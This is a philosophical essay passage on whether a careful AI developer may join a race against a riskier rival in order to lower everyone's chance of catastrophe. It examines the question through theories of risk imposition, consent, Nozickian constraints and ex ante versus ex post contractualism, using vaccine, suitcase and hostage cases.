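Suppose that Rival is about to lay ten traps in a wood and Careful can prevent this only by laying four of its own. Walkers will have more safe ground if Careful does so. A trap takes away the same option whoever lays it, so if risk is bad because it takes away options, there is reason to want as few traps as possible. This favours Careful's entry but doesn't prove that it is permissible. Death is just as bad for the victim whoever causes it, and believers in constraints still refuse to kill one person to save five. They can treat the right not to lose one's safe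 options in the same way. But the loss of options doesn't itself explain why Careful should care more about its own traps than about Rival's, so they would need to add something to Oberdiek's account, such as Steuwer's idea that each person has a separate claim against each agent.

Among his objections to the account, Bowen asks which option Shooter took away from Target, who was asleep and wasn't choosing anything. He also points out that playing roulette on a baby is wrong, though a baby has no plans to disrupt. His first question is especially hard for the account to answer in the case of AI. A trap leaves the rest of the wood safe, but a catastrophe that would kill people wherever they went and whatever they chose doesn't close off any particular option.

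A simpler idea is that people don't want to be at risk, and that frustrating this desire harms them. Bowen replies that we normally want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid harm. If you want snow so that you can ski, and it snows but you never ski, the snow did you no good. Likewise, if Target escapes harm, frustrating her wish to avoid risk does not harm her. Zhou defends the idea in *Undesirably risky affairs*, while conceding that it is widely unpopular. If this idea is right, it also supports looking at the total risk, because people who don't want to be in danger will presumably prefer 14% to 20%. Somebody might want not to be endangered *by Careful*, but then her complaint is about what Careful does to her, not about how much danger she is in.

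Bowen concludes that risk is either never harmful or harmful only in a few cases. Rowe (2022), in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, argues that a risk can't be a harm because it doesn't interfere with the victim's interests. Stefansson (2024), in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that it can be if we understand objective probabilities correctly.

If risk isn't a harm and only harm matters, then danger matters only because harm may follow, and someone who wants as little harm as possible should compare 14% with 20% and let Careful enter. But neither Bowen nor Rowe says that only harm matters. Rowe allows that imposing a risk may be wrong without being harmful, and Bowen assumes that what Shooter did matters morally. If they are right, what is wrong with it can't be a loss to Target, and the natural explanation is how Shooter treated her. So for anyone who is sure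 that Shooter wronged Target, the arguments against counting risk as harm support an agent-relative constraint, even though they might seem to help Careful.

### What counts as mistreating someone

Whether an agent-relative account of risk forbids Careful from building risky AI depends on what sort of treatment is wrong. Nozick's ban on using people doesn't obviously apply, since Careful's plan doesn't require anyone to be harmed.

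McCarthy, following a suggestion of Thomson's, says that the wrong may lie in the agent's intentions, since the man with the revolvers intends to impose a risk and the man with the toaster doesn't. Smith answers with a man whose toaster is broken. A stranger offers to make him toast if he will play roulette on his neighbour, using a gun from the enormous pile. The man only wants toast and has no wish to endanger anybody, but if he agrees, he is hardly any better than someone who plays for fun. His choice is shocking because he is willing to risk a life for so little.

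If imposing a risk is wrong because it shows contempt for the people endangered, Careful has a defence. It risks lives to put those same lives in less danger, not for something trivial, so it can say it shows no contempt for anyone. On this account, the wrong still lies in how the agent treats people, but whether the agent has mistreated them depends partly on its reason for taking the risk. Careful's position is much harder to defend if each person has a claim that Careful not endanger her, whatever its reasons.

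Hansson's view is somewhere in between. He starts from everyone's right not to be put at risk by other people's actions, then asks when that right can be overridden. Part of his answer is that others may expose you to a risk if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. For example, you and I may drive past each other's houses because we both benefit from a system that lets us drive. The risks and benefits that people exchange needn't be of the same kind.

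Careful is hard to fit into the kind of system Hansson describes, because the public imposes no comparable risk on Careful's staff in return. If the system is the whole race between Careful and Rival, people would be better protected if neither took part. Careful can answer that it didn't start the race and that, because Rival is already in it, Careful's entry benefits everyone. That may be true, but Hansson's condition applies to the system, and an unfair system can become less dangerous without becoming fair. Still, Hansson presents this condition as only part of a solution, which leaves room for other exceptions.

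### A driver who speeds to stop two others

Two drunk men are about to drive through a village, and each has a 5% chance of killing somebody. A woman could stop them both by closing a barrier, but to reach it in time she would have to speed through the village herself, with a 4% chance of killing somebody. There is no time to call the police. If she does nothing, the chance of a death is just under 10%.

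Many people would say she may speed. Few of them would let her run down a cyclist so that the wreck blocked the road, even if the two men were certain to kill one person each and she had no other way to stop them. If these judgments are right, the constraint on risking is not simply the constraint on killing applied to smaller probabilities.

Her case does not show that Careful may enter, even though Careful adds the same 4% risk and removes about as much. If the village has a thousand people, all equally exposed, her speeding gives each of them a one in 25,000 chance of death, while Careful would give each person a one in 25 chance. A limit on what one may do to any individual could easily permit her drive and forbid Careful's entry. Hansson's view might also treat the two differently, because any villager might benefit from a general practice of letting people speed in such emergencies,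 and so could reasonably welcome it.

The case matches Careful's numbers if only one man is out walking. By speeding, the woman would expose him to a 4% chance of death and spare him a chance of almost 10%. It still seems that she may do it, and he would probably thank her. But if he is walking on a side road that the drunk men won't use, and they threaten somebody else instead, her speeding would expose him to a 4% chance of death for a stranger's sake. It is much less clear that she may do that. The driver and the probabilities are the same in both versions, so the difference can't come from a rule about how much risk an agent may impose.

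## When the people put at risk are also the people protected

Careful's plan resembles the version of the speeding case in which the driver endangers the same man she protects. Everyone alive would face 4 points of risk from Careful's system but escape 10 points from Rival's. In the usual puzzle about constraints, by contrast, the sixth person dies so that five others can live, and does not benefit.

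This matters because of Nozick's reason for having constraints at all. A person who goes to the dentist to avoid worse pain later both suffers the pain and gets the benefit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick argues that a society that harms some members for the greater good of the rest is different, because no social entity exists to suffer the pain and then enjoy the benefit, and a person whom others sacrifice "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice." But under Careful's plan everybody does get such a good, at least in prospect, because each person is 6 percentage points less likely to die.

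*One-by-One* (Steuwer 2020) illustrates the difference with a family. A child has a painful disability, and treatment would mean moving to the city, away from friends and the countryside. If the same child would bear the losses from moving, the parents need only ask whether the gain outweighs them. If a healthy sibling would bear the losses instead, comparing the gain and the loss is no longer enough to decide. Steuwer thinks the parents might be allowed to move even if the sibling lost somewhat more than the disabled child gained.

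The philosopher Kacper Kowalczyk came up with a case closer to Careful's, which *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* retells. A train is about to hit two people, and a third is on a footbridge above the track. All three are shut in suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop the train but kill the person inside. It would also cut each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third, so all three would vote for it.

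Deontologists disagree about this case. Those who would push face a problem if pushing takes an hour and they can see who is inside after half an hour. At that point pushing is no longer in everyone's interest, because one known person would die to save two others. They then have to stop, and they have frightened someone for nothing.

Careful's plan avoids this difficulty. Setiya (2020), in *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, argues that not knowing who will die affects the ethics of killing, but Careful's managers already know that if their system kills anyone, it will kill everyone, including their own families. Nothing they learn later could reveal a conflict between one person's survival and another's, because either everybody lives or everybody dies. Pushing the suitcase always leaves one person dead for the benefit of two others, but entering the race never leaves some people dead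 for the benefit of others. So even a deontologist who wouldn't push the suitcase could let Careful enter the race.

### Endangering people for their own good

Under Nozick's argument, benefiting someone is not enough to justify using force on her. He says that a ban on sacrificing one person for another must be supplemented by further steps to reach a ban on forcing someone for her own benefit. He thinks those steps depend on the fact that each individual has his own life to lead. I can object to others running my life for me as well as to their using it up for their own purposes.

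Suppose an operation would lower a woman's chance of dying from 20% to 14%, and she refuses it. If the surgeon sedates her and operates anyway, he wrongs her, even if he is right about the odds and she recovers. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen describes constraints that come from rational agents' authority to direct their own lives, even imprudently. In *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights*, Sheintul (2022) reports Daniel Groll's view that paternalism between competent adults always violates a right.

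A person can have this complaint even if they never refused anything. A pharmacist might learn that a customer's medicine has a 20% chance of killing her and, without telling her, replace it with one that has a 14% chance. She would be safer, but she would have every reason to be furious that he didn't ask her first.

Careful could reply that the customer chose her medicine, or at least agreed to take it, whereas hardly anybody chose Rival. That matters, because Careful would not be overriding people's plans by replacing a danger they never wanted. But it would still be deciding for them whether to accept one company's danger in exchange for protection from another's.

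Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, would tell Careful to go ahead if its figures were right. He argues that it is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and that many such acts toward individuals can amount to an act toward a group. In a version of the suitcase case, each of three buttons cuts one person's risk from two thirds to one third without affecting the other two people. Pressing all three has the same effect as pushing the suitcase. Careful might imagine eight billion buttons, each of which cuts one person's risk from 20% to 14%.

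If Careful could have asked me first, though, whether it may press the button that puts me at risk doesn't depend only on my odds. There is no time to consult three people in suitcases in front of a train, but Careful could consult the people Rival threatens.

Failing to ask may still be excusable. Thomson (1990) thinks we may infringe a person's claim if doing so gives somebody a large enough advantage. She measures the advantage by multiplying the increase in the probability of something good by how good it would be. If kicking A will very probably save B's life, she is inclined to say I may kick A, even if B then dies anyway. The advantage must also fall on the right people, as it does if A and B are the same person. Even then it must be large enough, and Thomson thinks the required size depends on how bad the infringement is for the person who has the claim. A kick in exchange for a life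 is an easy case, but Careful would be exposing people to 4 points of risk of death to protect them from 10.

### Consent, presumed and refused

If everyone agreed to Careful's entry, most of this objection would disappear, even if they agreed only because they feared Rival. A cancer patient can validly consent to dangerous surgery even though the alternative is death, because the surgeon didn't give her cancer. But valid consent also requires honest figures. Careful's 8% is its own estimate, and a critic who expected Rival to build anyway could put the total risk at 26.4%. If someone agreed to a 14% risk on Careful's word, it's doubtful that she consented to the risk she actually faced.

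Presumed consent is weaker. Doctors operate on an unconscious accident victim because she can't answer and would almost certainly say yes. They may not presume her consent if she is awake, or if they find a card in her purse refusing the treatment. The race with Rival gives Careful time to ask a great many people, so it can't presume the whole world's consent. Perhaps it can presume consent on behalf of babies. *The Duty Against Paternalism* rejects even this kind of exception, arguing that it is consequentialist and not liberal to believe we may be paternalistic towards those who cannot consent.

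Asking everyone for consent creates a different problem. Häggström reports Hansson's point that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and that anything less shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals could not opt out. If one person in a million refused, Careful would face 8,000 vetoes.

If each person's veto applied only to Careful, a single refusal would leave everyone facing the 20% risk from Rival, including all the people who had said yes. If it applied to Rival too, one refusal would stop both companies. Nobody would then need Careful's protection, and the preemption argument would lose its first premise.

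Häggström concludes that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't suit projects on this scale, but he doesn't think companies may go ahead without asking anyone. He wants democratic consent through elections in which the risk of AI is a central issue and voters understand it. He saw no such consent in August 2025.

The significance of such a vote would depend on the options offered. If the only options were Careful's 14% risk and Rival's 20%, most people would presumably choose Careful. If "neither" were also on the ballot, many of them would choose that, and Careful could not honestly cite their second choice as approval of the race. It could say only that they preferred its entry to the only alternative it could offer. Nor would people who voted against Careful have consented by being outvoted.

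### People who do not gain, or do not want to

Some people would refuse to be endangered by any builder, even to escape a worse danger from another. Their odds improve by the same 6 points as everyone else's, but Careful can't exempt them the way a surgeon can decline to operate on a patient who refuses. If Careful claims to act for their sake, it is overriding their refusal. If it claims to act for the sake of people who want protection, it is endangering the refusers for the benefit of others, which is what Nozick objected to. The refusers have a weaker complaint than the sixth victim because they end up safer, but being among the people protected doesn't make their refusal irrelevant.

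Other people would not end up safer. Suppose that if Careful wins, it finishes five years earlier than Rival would have. A man who will die of old age within those five years faces no risk from AI if Careful stays out. If Careful enters, he has a 4% chance of being killed by its system and gains no safety in return. A great many of the world's eight billion people would be in his position.

A few might be safer under Rival, if its catastrophe would spare some people. Rival might have built shelters for its staff, or designed its system to protect one country. For somebody whose risk from Rival is 2% instead of 20%, Careful's entry changes the risk to

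0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 2% = 5%.

Total risk to the rest of humanity still falls, but this person's more than doubles.

Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, examines a real case from the Second World War, in which redirecting enemy bombs would put one part of a population in more danger to reduce the danger to another. She treats it as a possible exception to the rule against harming innocent people without their consent. That decision fell to a government with a duty to protect both groups, and it's harder to see what would authorise a company to make a similar one.

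People not yet born don't fit the pattern well either. A child born next year will face the same dangers as everyone else, and nobody can ask her in advance. People who would be born after a catastrophe will never exist if it happens, so Careful's system would not kill them. If there is no catastrophe, which people are born will probably depend on which company won, since an event that large would change who meets whom and when they have children. So it's hard to say of any particular person in the distant future that Careful exchanged *her* larger danger for a smaller one.

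Häggström cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could yet live on this planet. On that estimate, lowering the risk by 6 percentage points would add 600 trillion lives on average. This makes a low total risk look even more important, but it doesn't show that the people Careful endangers are the ones who benefit. Häggström now considers future generations an impractical detour in arguments about AI, since people alive today might be dead by 2030.

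### What is left of the constraint

If the constraint exists because people are specially responsible for their own acts, it still applies when the people put at risk are also the people protected, but this explanation for it becomes less attractive. Someone who refuses to kill the sixth person can at least point to a person who is better off because she refused. A manager who keeps Careful out of the race can point only to people like the old man, because nearly everyone else she declines to endanger is in more danger as a result. If she says that what matters is that the danger won't come from *her*, it is hard to answer the charge that she cares too much about keeping her hands clean.

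On a victim-based account, whether the constraint still applies when the people put at risk are also protected depends on what a person's status is supposed to protect. If people are inviolable because nobody may use them up for the sake of others, most of the constraint disappears, and what remains protects people who do not gain. Burri instead bases the status on our capacity to shape our lives according to our own ideas of the good, which gives each of us the primary say over what others may do to us. On this account, people who haven't agreed to Careful's entry can still object to it, even if it would make them safer.

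In *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, Carlsmith challenges victim-based views on this point with the case of Maria, who will die unless she reaches a hospital quickly. She may drive past Wilfred if he is dying at the roadside, but she may not run him over if he is stuck on a narrow bridge in her way. Wilfred dies either way, and Carlsmith can't see why Wilfred should care whether Maria kills him or lets him die. He asks why Maria should have to give up her life for this difference if it doesn't matter to Wilfred.

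Thomson does think that how we die matters to us. She would rather be hit by a trolley than cut up for her organs, though she doesn't think this explains why a surgeon may not kill for organs. People would have even less reason to care whether they died because of Careful's system or Rival's. So if a constraint has to protect something its beneficiaries have reason to care about, the strongest candidate left is having a say, and people might reasonably give up some of their say for 6 points of safety.

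On Steuwer's relational account, each person has her own claim against Careful. Suppose I owe you four pounds, and Rival owes you ten and is about to leave the country. Without asking, I spend your four pounds on a lawyer, who makes Rival pay. You end up with ten pounds instead of four, and you'll probably forgive me. But if you had told me not to spend your money, I couldn't defend myself by pointing out that you came out ahead. Similarly, most of the people Careful puts at risk are also protected, which gives them a good reason to waive their claims, but they keep those claims unless they waive them. The old man who will die before Rival finishes has no such reason, because Rival's AI would never have endangered him and the risk Careful imposes on him protects only other people.

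## Ex ante contractualism and a lower risk for everyone

Careful's managers might be able to justify entering the race to each person they would endanger, even if nobody had waived a claim against them. Contractualists think the rightness of an act depends on whether such a justification exists. T. M. Scanlon, who set out the best-known version of the view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one somebody could reasonably reject. Since the test depends on what people could reasonably reject rather than what they have agreed to, it applies even though Careful has asked nobody.

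Contractualists say that a person can object to a principle because of what it would do to her. They call this objection a complaint, and they don't let her add other people's complaints to her own. Steuwer (2021) retells an example of Scanlon's in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. Jones, a worker, has had an accident in a television station and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The station can save him only by interrupting a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be upset, but each viewer's complaint is trivial next to Jones's, so the station must interrupt the broadcast however many people are watching.

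Contractualists compare complaints one person at a time for the same reason Nozick gave for constraints, which is that nobody suffers the total. They therefore look for the strongest complaint that any single person has against each option, and choose the option where that complaint is weakest. The 480 million deaths that Careful's entry would prevent on average don't enter this comparison, which depends on what Careful could say to any one person about what it is doing to her.

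### Frick's three vaccines

Scanlon's test is hard to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed, and contractualists disagree about how to do it. Aaron James, Rahul Kumar and Johann Frick judge an act by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. On their view, called ex ante contractualism, a one in a thousand chance of death gives you a complaint only a thousandth as strong as one against certain death. Ex post contractualists judge the act by how people will fare in the outcome. If we know that somebody will die, they give that person the full complaint, even though we don't yet know who it will be.

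Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, brings out the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines. As Rüger (2018) describes them in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, they work like this:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, independently of the other children.
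- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children completely but does nothing for 1,000 others, whose names we know.

Everybody agrees that Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3, because a child who is certain to die has a stronger complaint than a child who will lose the use of a leg. The disagreement is about Vaccine 2. If we use it, about a thousand children will die, and at least one almost certainly will. An ex post contractualist gives that child a complaint against death, which again outweighs a complaint against a paralysed leg, and so chooses Vaccine 1. On the ex ante view, each child can object to Vaccine 2 only because it carries a 0.1% risk of death, so it is the best of the three.

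Frick supports the ex ante answer by asking what we would do if there were only one child, Ann. Rüger assigns full health a value of 10 for her, life with one paralysed leg 8 and death 0, so Vaccine 1 has an expected value of 8 and Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would give her Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happened afterwards, we could tell each child that we had done what was best for them given what we knew. More generally, under the ex ante Pareto principle, we should choose an option if it gives everybody better prospects than any other.

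The ex post view also has trouble with ordinary life. If a country builds roads and bridges for long enough, somebody will die, and a complaint about dying outweighs anyone's complaint about a slow journey. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that the principles contractualists have proposed either amount to aggregation under another name or would rule out all action if extended to everyday conduct that carries some risk. According to Rüger, Scanlon first held the ex post view but gave it up, and he credited an early version of Frick's article for the change.

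Ex post contractualists can soften their view by discounting complaints too. Steuwer suggests that they rank people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, and then discount the complaint at each position by how likely the person in that position is to be harmed. Under Vaccine 2 the worst-off child is virtually certain to die, so the discount makes almost no difference. If there were only a 1% chance that even one child would die, the worst-off child's complaint would have a hundredth of its full strength.

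### Better off than when?

An ex ante contractualist who applies this to Careful must first decide what to compare each person's risk with. The table gives each person's chance of dying in the catastrophe, depending on what each company does.

| | Careful stays out | Careful enters |
|---|---|---|
| Rival builds | 20% | 14% |
| Rival does not build | 0% | 8% |

Everyone's risk is 20% if Careful stays out and 14% if it enters, so nobody seems to have a complaint against its entering. Everyone does have a complaint against its staying *out*, since that would leave their risk 6 points higher. The ex ante Pareto principle requires choosing what is better for everyone, so it would require Careful to enter, at least if its managers lost nothing by entering.

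To find out what Careful's own choice does to people, we have to hold Rival's choice fixed. Careful's entry lowers everyone's risk by 6 points if Rival builds (the top row) and raises it by 8 if Rival behaves as it should and does not build (the bottom row). Comparing Careful's entry with a world in which nobody builds changes Rival's choice as well. On that comparison everyone's risk rises from 0 to 14% and everyone has a complaint, but 10 of those points come from Rival.

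Contractualists usually define complaints in a way that leads to the top row. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) holds that you have a complaint if you would be better off under another available option. Rüger applies the same idea to the vaccines. If we can choose only between Vaccines 1 and 3, the children whom Vaccine 3 fails to save can complain that they might have lived with a paralysed leg, but not that they might have lived in full health, because neither vaccine would have given them that. Likewise, if Careful can stop Rival only by entering, Careful isn't withholding a world with no builders from anyone.

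But a virus does no wrong, so perhaps Careful shouldn't treat Rival's wrongdoing as if it were a virus. Rüger describes a case with a wrongdoer. A villain has put twenty-six hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the last box, killing a woman called Zeta, or at the other twenty-five, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but scar the people inside. If you refuse to choose, he will kill all twenty-six. Rüger assumes that you shouldn't refuse, and thinks contractualists will save Zeta. The scarred hostages could rightly say that they would have gone home unhurt without the villain, but their complaint is against him, because you never had the power to send them home unhurt.

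The villain can't use your justification. If he told the twenty-five that they should be glad he hadn't blown them up, they would answer that nobody else was going to. You can therefore treat his threat as fixed when you justify yourself, but he can't. In the same way, Careful can cite what Rival is going to do, but Rival can't cite its own plans as if they were outside its control. (It's harder to say what follows if each company cites the other.) Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, removes a villain from another philosopher's examples out of a worry that villains distort our judgement. But here it's hard to believe that the twenty-five would have a better complaint against you than if a faulty machine had been holding them.

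An opponent of Careful can reply that Scanlon's test is about principles, which apply to everyone. If everybody followed the principle that nobody may build such a system, each person's risk would be zero, so nobody should have to accept a principle that leaves her with 14%. But Rival isn't going to follow that principle, and we also need principles for situations in which other people do wrong. A person can insist that Rival may not build, and that Careful may not build if Rival stays out. If Rival is going ahead, though, a principle that keeps Careful out as well leaves her with a 20% risk, and it is hard to see what complaint about her prospects would make her prefer it. She may still object to having had no say, but that complaint is about consent and doesn't depend on the odds.

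So I would be wrong to say that Careful has ignored my interests merely because Rival ought not to build. Careful should use the top row, provided it can't change what Rival will do. That proviso matters because Curran's definition covers *every* available option, and Careful has more than two. Suppose it could spend its money campaigning for a ban instead of building. If the campaign had a 40% chance of stopping Rival, total risk would be 12%, and everyone would have a complaint of 2 points against Careful's entry. If the chance of success were anywhere above 30%, the campaign would be better than entry and would therefore be the baseline, even though a world in which nobody builds may not be.

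A man who sees a pickpocket reaching for the £20 in your coat might quickly take £14 himself, leaving the pickpocket only £6. If he kept the £14, you would be £14 worse off than you should be. He couldn't excuse himself by saying that the pickpocket would have taken all £20, because he could have given the £14 back. Careful would be in a similar position if it could reduce its system's risk from 8% to 5% by giving up some profit. Doing so would reduce the total risk from 14% to 12.5%. If Careful didn't do it, everyone would have a complaint of 1.5 percentage points against the system it built, even though they would be safer with that system than with Rival alone.

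### Objections to looking only at prospects

The ex ante view favours entering if Careful has no better option. But the view has serious critics, and Careful's defence would be weak if it relied on the parts they have shown to be mistaken.

One objection is that ex ante contractualism gives too much weight to identified victims. In a case of Frick's that Rüger discusses, a miner called Jones will die unless we rescue him, but the same money would make the mine safer for a hundred future workers and cut each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. That would save two lives on average. The ex ante contractualist rescues Jones, because his complaint against certain death is far stronger than any future worker's complaint about an extra risk of 2 percentage points. She would still rescue him if there were a thousand future workers and the safety work would save twenty lives on average.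 Frick thinks this goes too far and would let general well-being override contractualism in such cases, which Rüger finds ad hoc.

Francis (2024) uses more extreme numbers in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. A lottery will pick a trillion victims at random from a quintillion inhabitants of Andromeda, and we can either save all the victims or prevent a Californian called Ted from losing his left hand. Each Andromedan has a one in a million chance of death, which is presumably trivial compared with the certain loss of a hand, so the ex ante view seems to imply that we should save the hand. This is a good reason to doubt the view in general. But Careful isn't favouring anyone like Jones or Ted, because the eight billion people it would endanger all have the same prospects, and so do the eight billion it would protect.

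A related objection is that the verdict depends on how we describe people. If the villain paints his glass boxes so that nobody can see who is in the last one, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being there. Rüger assumes that a scarred life is worth 9.5 out of 10, so each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if the villain shoots at the last box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante contractualist who would have saved Zeta must now let the villain kill whoever is in the last box. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should change the verdict.

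Steuwer accepts much of this criticism but still defends an ex ante view. He imagines a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other disease y, but she doesn't know which is which. The same treatment is best for both if she thinks of them by name, but their interests conflict if she thinks of them as the patient with x and the patient with y. Steuwer thinks the second way is better, because she knows there is a conflict and shouldn't hide it from herself. On his view, a victim whose fate is already settled is "doomed" and has a full complaint, even if we can't identify her. But if a genuinely random process has yet to pick the victim, nobody is doomed, and everyone has only a small complaint.

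Everyone in Careful's case shares the same fate, so there is no such conflict to hide. A named resident of Santa Barbara, the person with the rarest gene and the person who will end up worst off each face a 14% risk if Careful enters and a 20% risk if it doesn't.

The third objection concerns sequences of choices. *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* (Horton 2020) directs it at views on which many paralysed people can outweigh one death but headaches never can. In Wu's version, you walk down a long corridor with a person in a room on either side at each step. Each time you press a button, you cure the headache of the person on your left but give the person on your right one ticket in an enormous lottery. Whoever holds the winning ticket dies at the end. Each press seems fine, since we think it fine to drive to the shop for someone's aspirin despite the small risk of killing somebody. But if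 you press every button, somebody dies so that other people don't have headaches, and most of us would reject that as a single choice. Wu shows that similar conflicts arise without any risk, and blames the assumption that a series of permissible choices must add up to a permissible result.

An ex ante contractualist can keep pressing as long as the tickets go to different people, because no one is ever in much danger. She has a problem if they all go to one man, because each press adds only a trivial amount to his risk, but by the end he is certain to die to spare others headaches. Under Careful's plan, whoever gets a ticket also gets the benefit. If each of Careful's decisions lowers everyone's risk whatever it decides at the other stages, then all the decisions together also lower everyone's risk.

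But Careful makes more than one decision, and they aren't all alike. Frick defends the Decomposition Test, which, as Steuwer explains, requires us to be able to justify each act to each person at the time we do it. The test is meant for cases like a policy of choosing a few people by lot for harmful medical experiments. The policy might improve everyone's prospects before the draw, but once the names are known, the experimenters can't justify the experiments to the people chosen.

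Careful passes the Decomposition Test only if running its system, not just winning the race, protects people from Rival. Careful first joins the race and then, if it wins, decides whether to switch its system on. If Rival would otherwise finish its own system, and Careful's system would prevent that, switching it on lowers everyone's risk from 20% to 8% and passes the test. But if Rival would give up as soon as it lost, leaving the system off would carry no risk, and switching it on would raise everyone's risk from zero to 8%. Careful could then have entered, won half the time and never used what it built, for a total risk of 10% instead of 14%. In that case, the lower risk that justified entering the race doesn't justify switching the system on, which would need some other benefit.

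### When everyone shares the same fate

Vaccine 2 divides contractualists because some children will live and others will die. Extinction doesn't divide people into survivors and victims, and Steuwer shows why this matters with two cases. In the first, a giant roulette wheel will kill exactly one of forty million Californians. In the second, a gas has a one in forty million chance of becoming toxic and killing them all. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and the expected number of deaths in each is one. With the wheel, someone is certain to die, and an ex post contractualist can appeal to that person's complaint. With the gas, even the worst-off Californian has only a one in forty million chance of dying, so the discounted ex post complaint is as strong as the ex ante one.

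Careful's case has the same structure as the gas case. The worst-off person, like everyone else, has a 14% chance of dying if Careful enters and a 20% chance if it stays out. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints as Steuwer suggests must therefore agree with the ex ante contractualist that entry is better.

The agreement goes deeper than a coincidence of numbers. The best ex post reply to the argument about Ann, which Steuwer also discusses, is that Vaccine 2 is good for every child only because we are ignorant. A guardian of all million children who knew everything would know that some of them were going to die from it, and would object on their behalf. Now give such a guardian to the whole human race. If flaws in the two companies' systems are independent, there are three possibilities:

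- Careful wins with a flawed system when Rival's would have been safe. This has a probability of 0.5 × 8% × 80% = 3.2%, and everyone dies who would have lived if Careful had stayed out.
- Careful wins with a safe system when Rival's would have been flawed. This has a probability of 0.5 × 92% × 20% = 9.2%, and everyone lives who would otherwise have died.
- Careful's entry makes no difference to who survives, which has a probability of 87.6%.

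Once the guardian knew which of these was true, she might tell Careful to stay out or to enter, but she would never have to sacrifice one person in her care for another. The remaining gamble has 9.2% on one side and 3.2% on the other, and each person individually faces both sides.

Sophia Reibetanz's ex post view gives the same result. According to Steuwer, she would count the complaint of an unknown future victim in full only if we know that somebody will be harmed, and would otherwise go by people's prospects. He thinks this distinction is too fragile to rely on, because even a tiny chance that nobody is hurt, such as the chance that a tossed coin lands on its edge, would change the method. But Careful's catastrophe is far from certain, so on this view we should compare 14% with 20%.

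Careful's managers should notice a drawback of this agreement, which is that neither view gives any weight to the number of people who would die. Curran describes a philanthropist who can either save ten patients from certain death or fund AI safety research that would halve a one in a million risk to each of a hundred million people. The research would save fifty lives on average, but because the catastrophe would kill all hundred million or none, both the ex ante and the ex post view favour the ten patients. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, whose title refers to the Against Malaria Foundation, likewise finds that contractualism is more favourable to helping the world's poor than to projects that reduce existential risk.

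The same reasoning could rule out Careful's project. Suppose Careful could finish first only by running a test that was certain to kill one engineer. The engineer's risk of death would rise from 20% to 100%. His complaint of 80 points would outweigh anyone else's complaint of 6, so Careful would have to leave eight billion people at the higher risk.

Someone who lets large enough complaints add up can avoid this conclusion. Curran proposes that a smaller complaint can count beside a greater one only if you may refuse to bear the smaller harm to save someone else from the greater. You must cross a road to help a choking child, despite the tiny chance that a car will hit you. But most people would say you may refuse to take a 6% risk of death to save a stranger, so the eight billion 6-point complaints against Careful's staying out pass her test. Francis thinks much smaller risks should also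 count. He would protect eight million New Yorkers from a one in ten thousand chance of death rather than save a hundred Texans from certain death, since this would save eight hundred people on average.

### When some people's danger rises

So far I have assumed that Careful changes everyone's risk by the same amount. But if Rival had designed its system to protect one country, Careful's entry might raise the risk to people there from 2% to 5%. Each of them would then have a complaint of 3 percentage points against entry. Everyone else would have a complaint of 6 points against Careful's staying out, so an ex ante contractualist who compares individual complaints in pairs would still let Careful in.

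She would say so however many people Rival had protected. If they made up 70% of the world's population, the average person's risk would be

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%

with Careful out of the race, and

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 14% = 7.7%

with Careful in it. Entry would cause 24 million more deaths on average, and the strongest single complaint would still be against staying out. So ex ante contractualism is not just a roundabout way of telling developers to lower total risk. It can permit a developer to build when premise 2 is false.

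It can also forbid building when premise 2 is true. Suppose a million people live where Careful's safety measures don't work, so that its system would kill them with a probability of 40% instead of 8%. Careful's entry would raise their risk from 20% to 30%, while everyone else's would fall to 14% as before. Each of the million would have a complaint of 10 points if Careful entered, and everyone else would have a complaint of 6 points if it didn't, so Careful must stay out. On average, staying out would save 100,000 of the million, but about 480 million other people would die who would otherwise have lived. Most people will find that hard to accept, and Frick could again say that such a difference in well-being overrides contractualism. Someone who adds up complaints of similar size would also let Careful build, since 6 points is not trivial compared with 10.

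The ex ante and ex post views come apart again if nobody knows who the unlucky million are. Let Careful's safety measures work equally well everywhere, but give its system, besides the 8% chance of killing everyone, a 50% chance of killing a million people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Spread over eight billion people, the extra danger is tiny, and each person's risk is about 14.003%. On the ex ante view nobody has a complaint. But the worst-off person now dies with a probability of

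0.5 × (8% + 50%) + 0.5 × 20% = 39%,

compared with 20% if Careful stays out. An ex post contractualist would give that person a complaint of 19 points, whoever she turns out to be, and keep Careful out.

If Careful ran a test that identified the million vulnerable people, each of them would face a 39% risk, and the ex ante view would forbid entry too. Careful could keep its permission by not running the test. Steuwer's version removes this incentive to avoid the test if it is already determined who the million are, perhaps by a weakness in one country's power grid, because they can then complain before anyone has identified them. If a random process has yet to select them, his version lets Careful enter. Frick would excuse Careful from running the test only if the test cost more than people could justifiably expect Careful to spend, and with a million lives at stake, it would have to be very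 expensive.

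## Responsibility for what rivals freely choose to do

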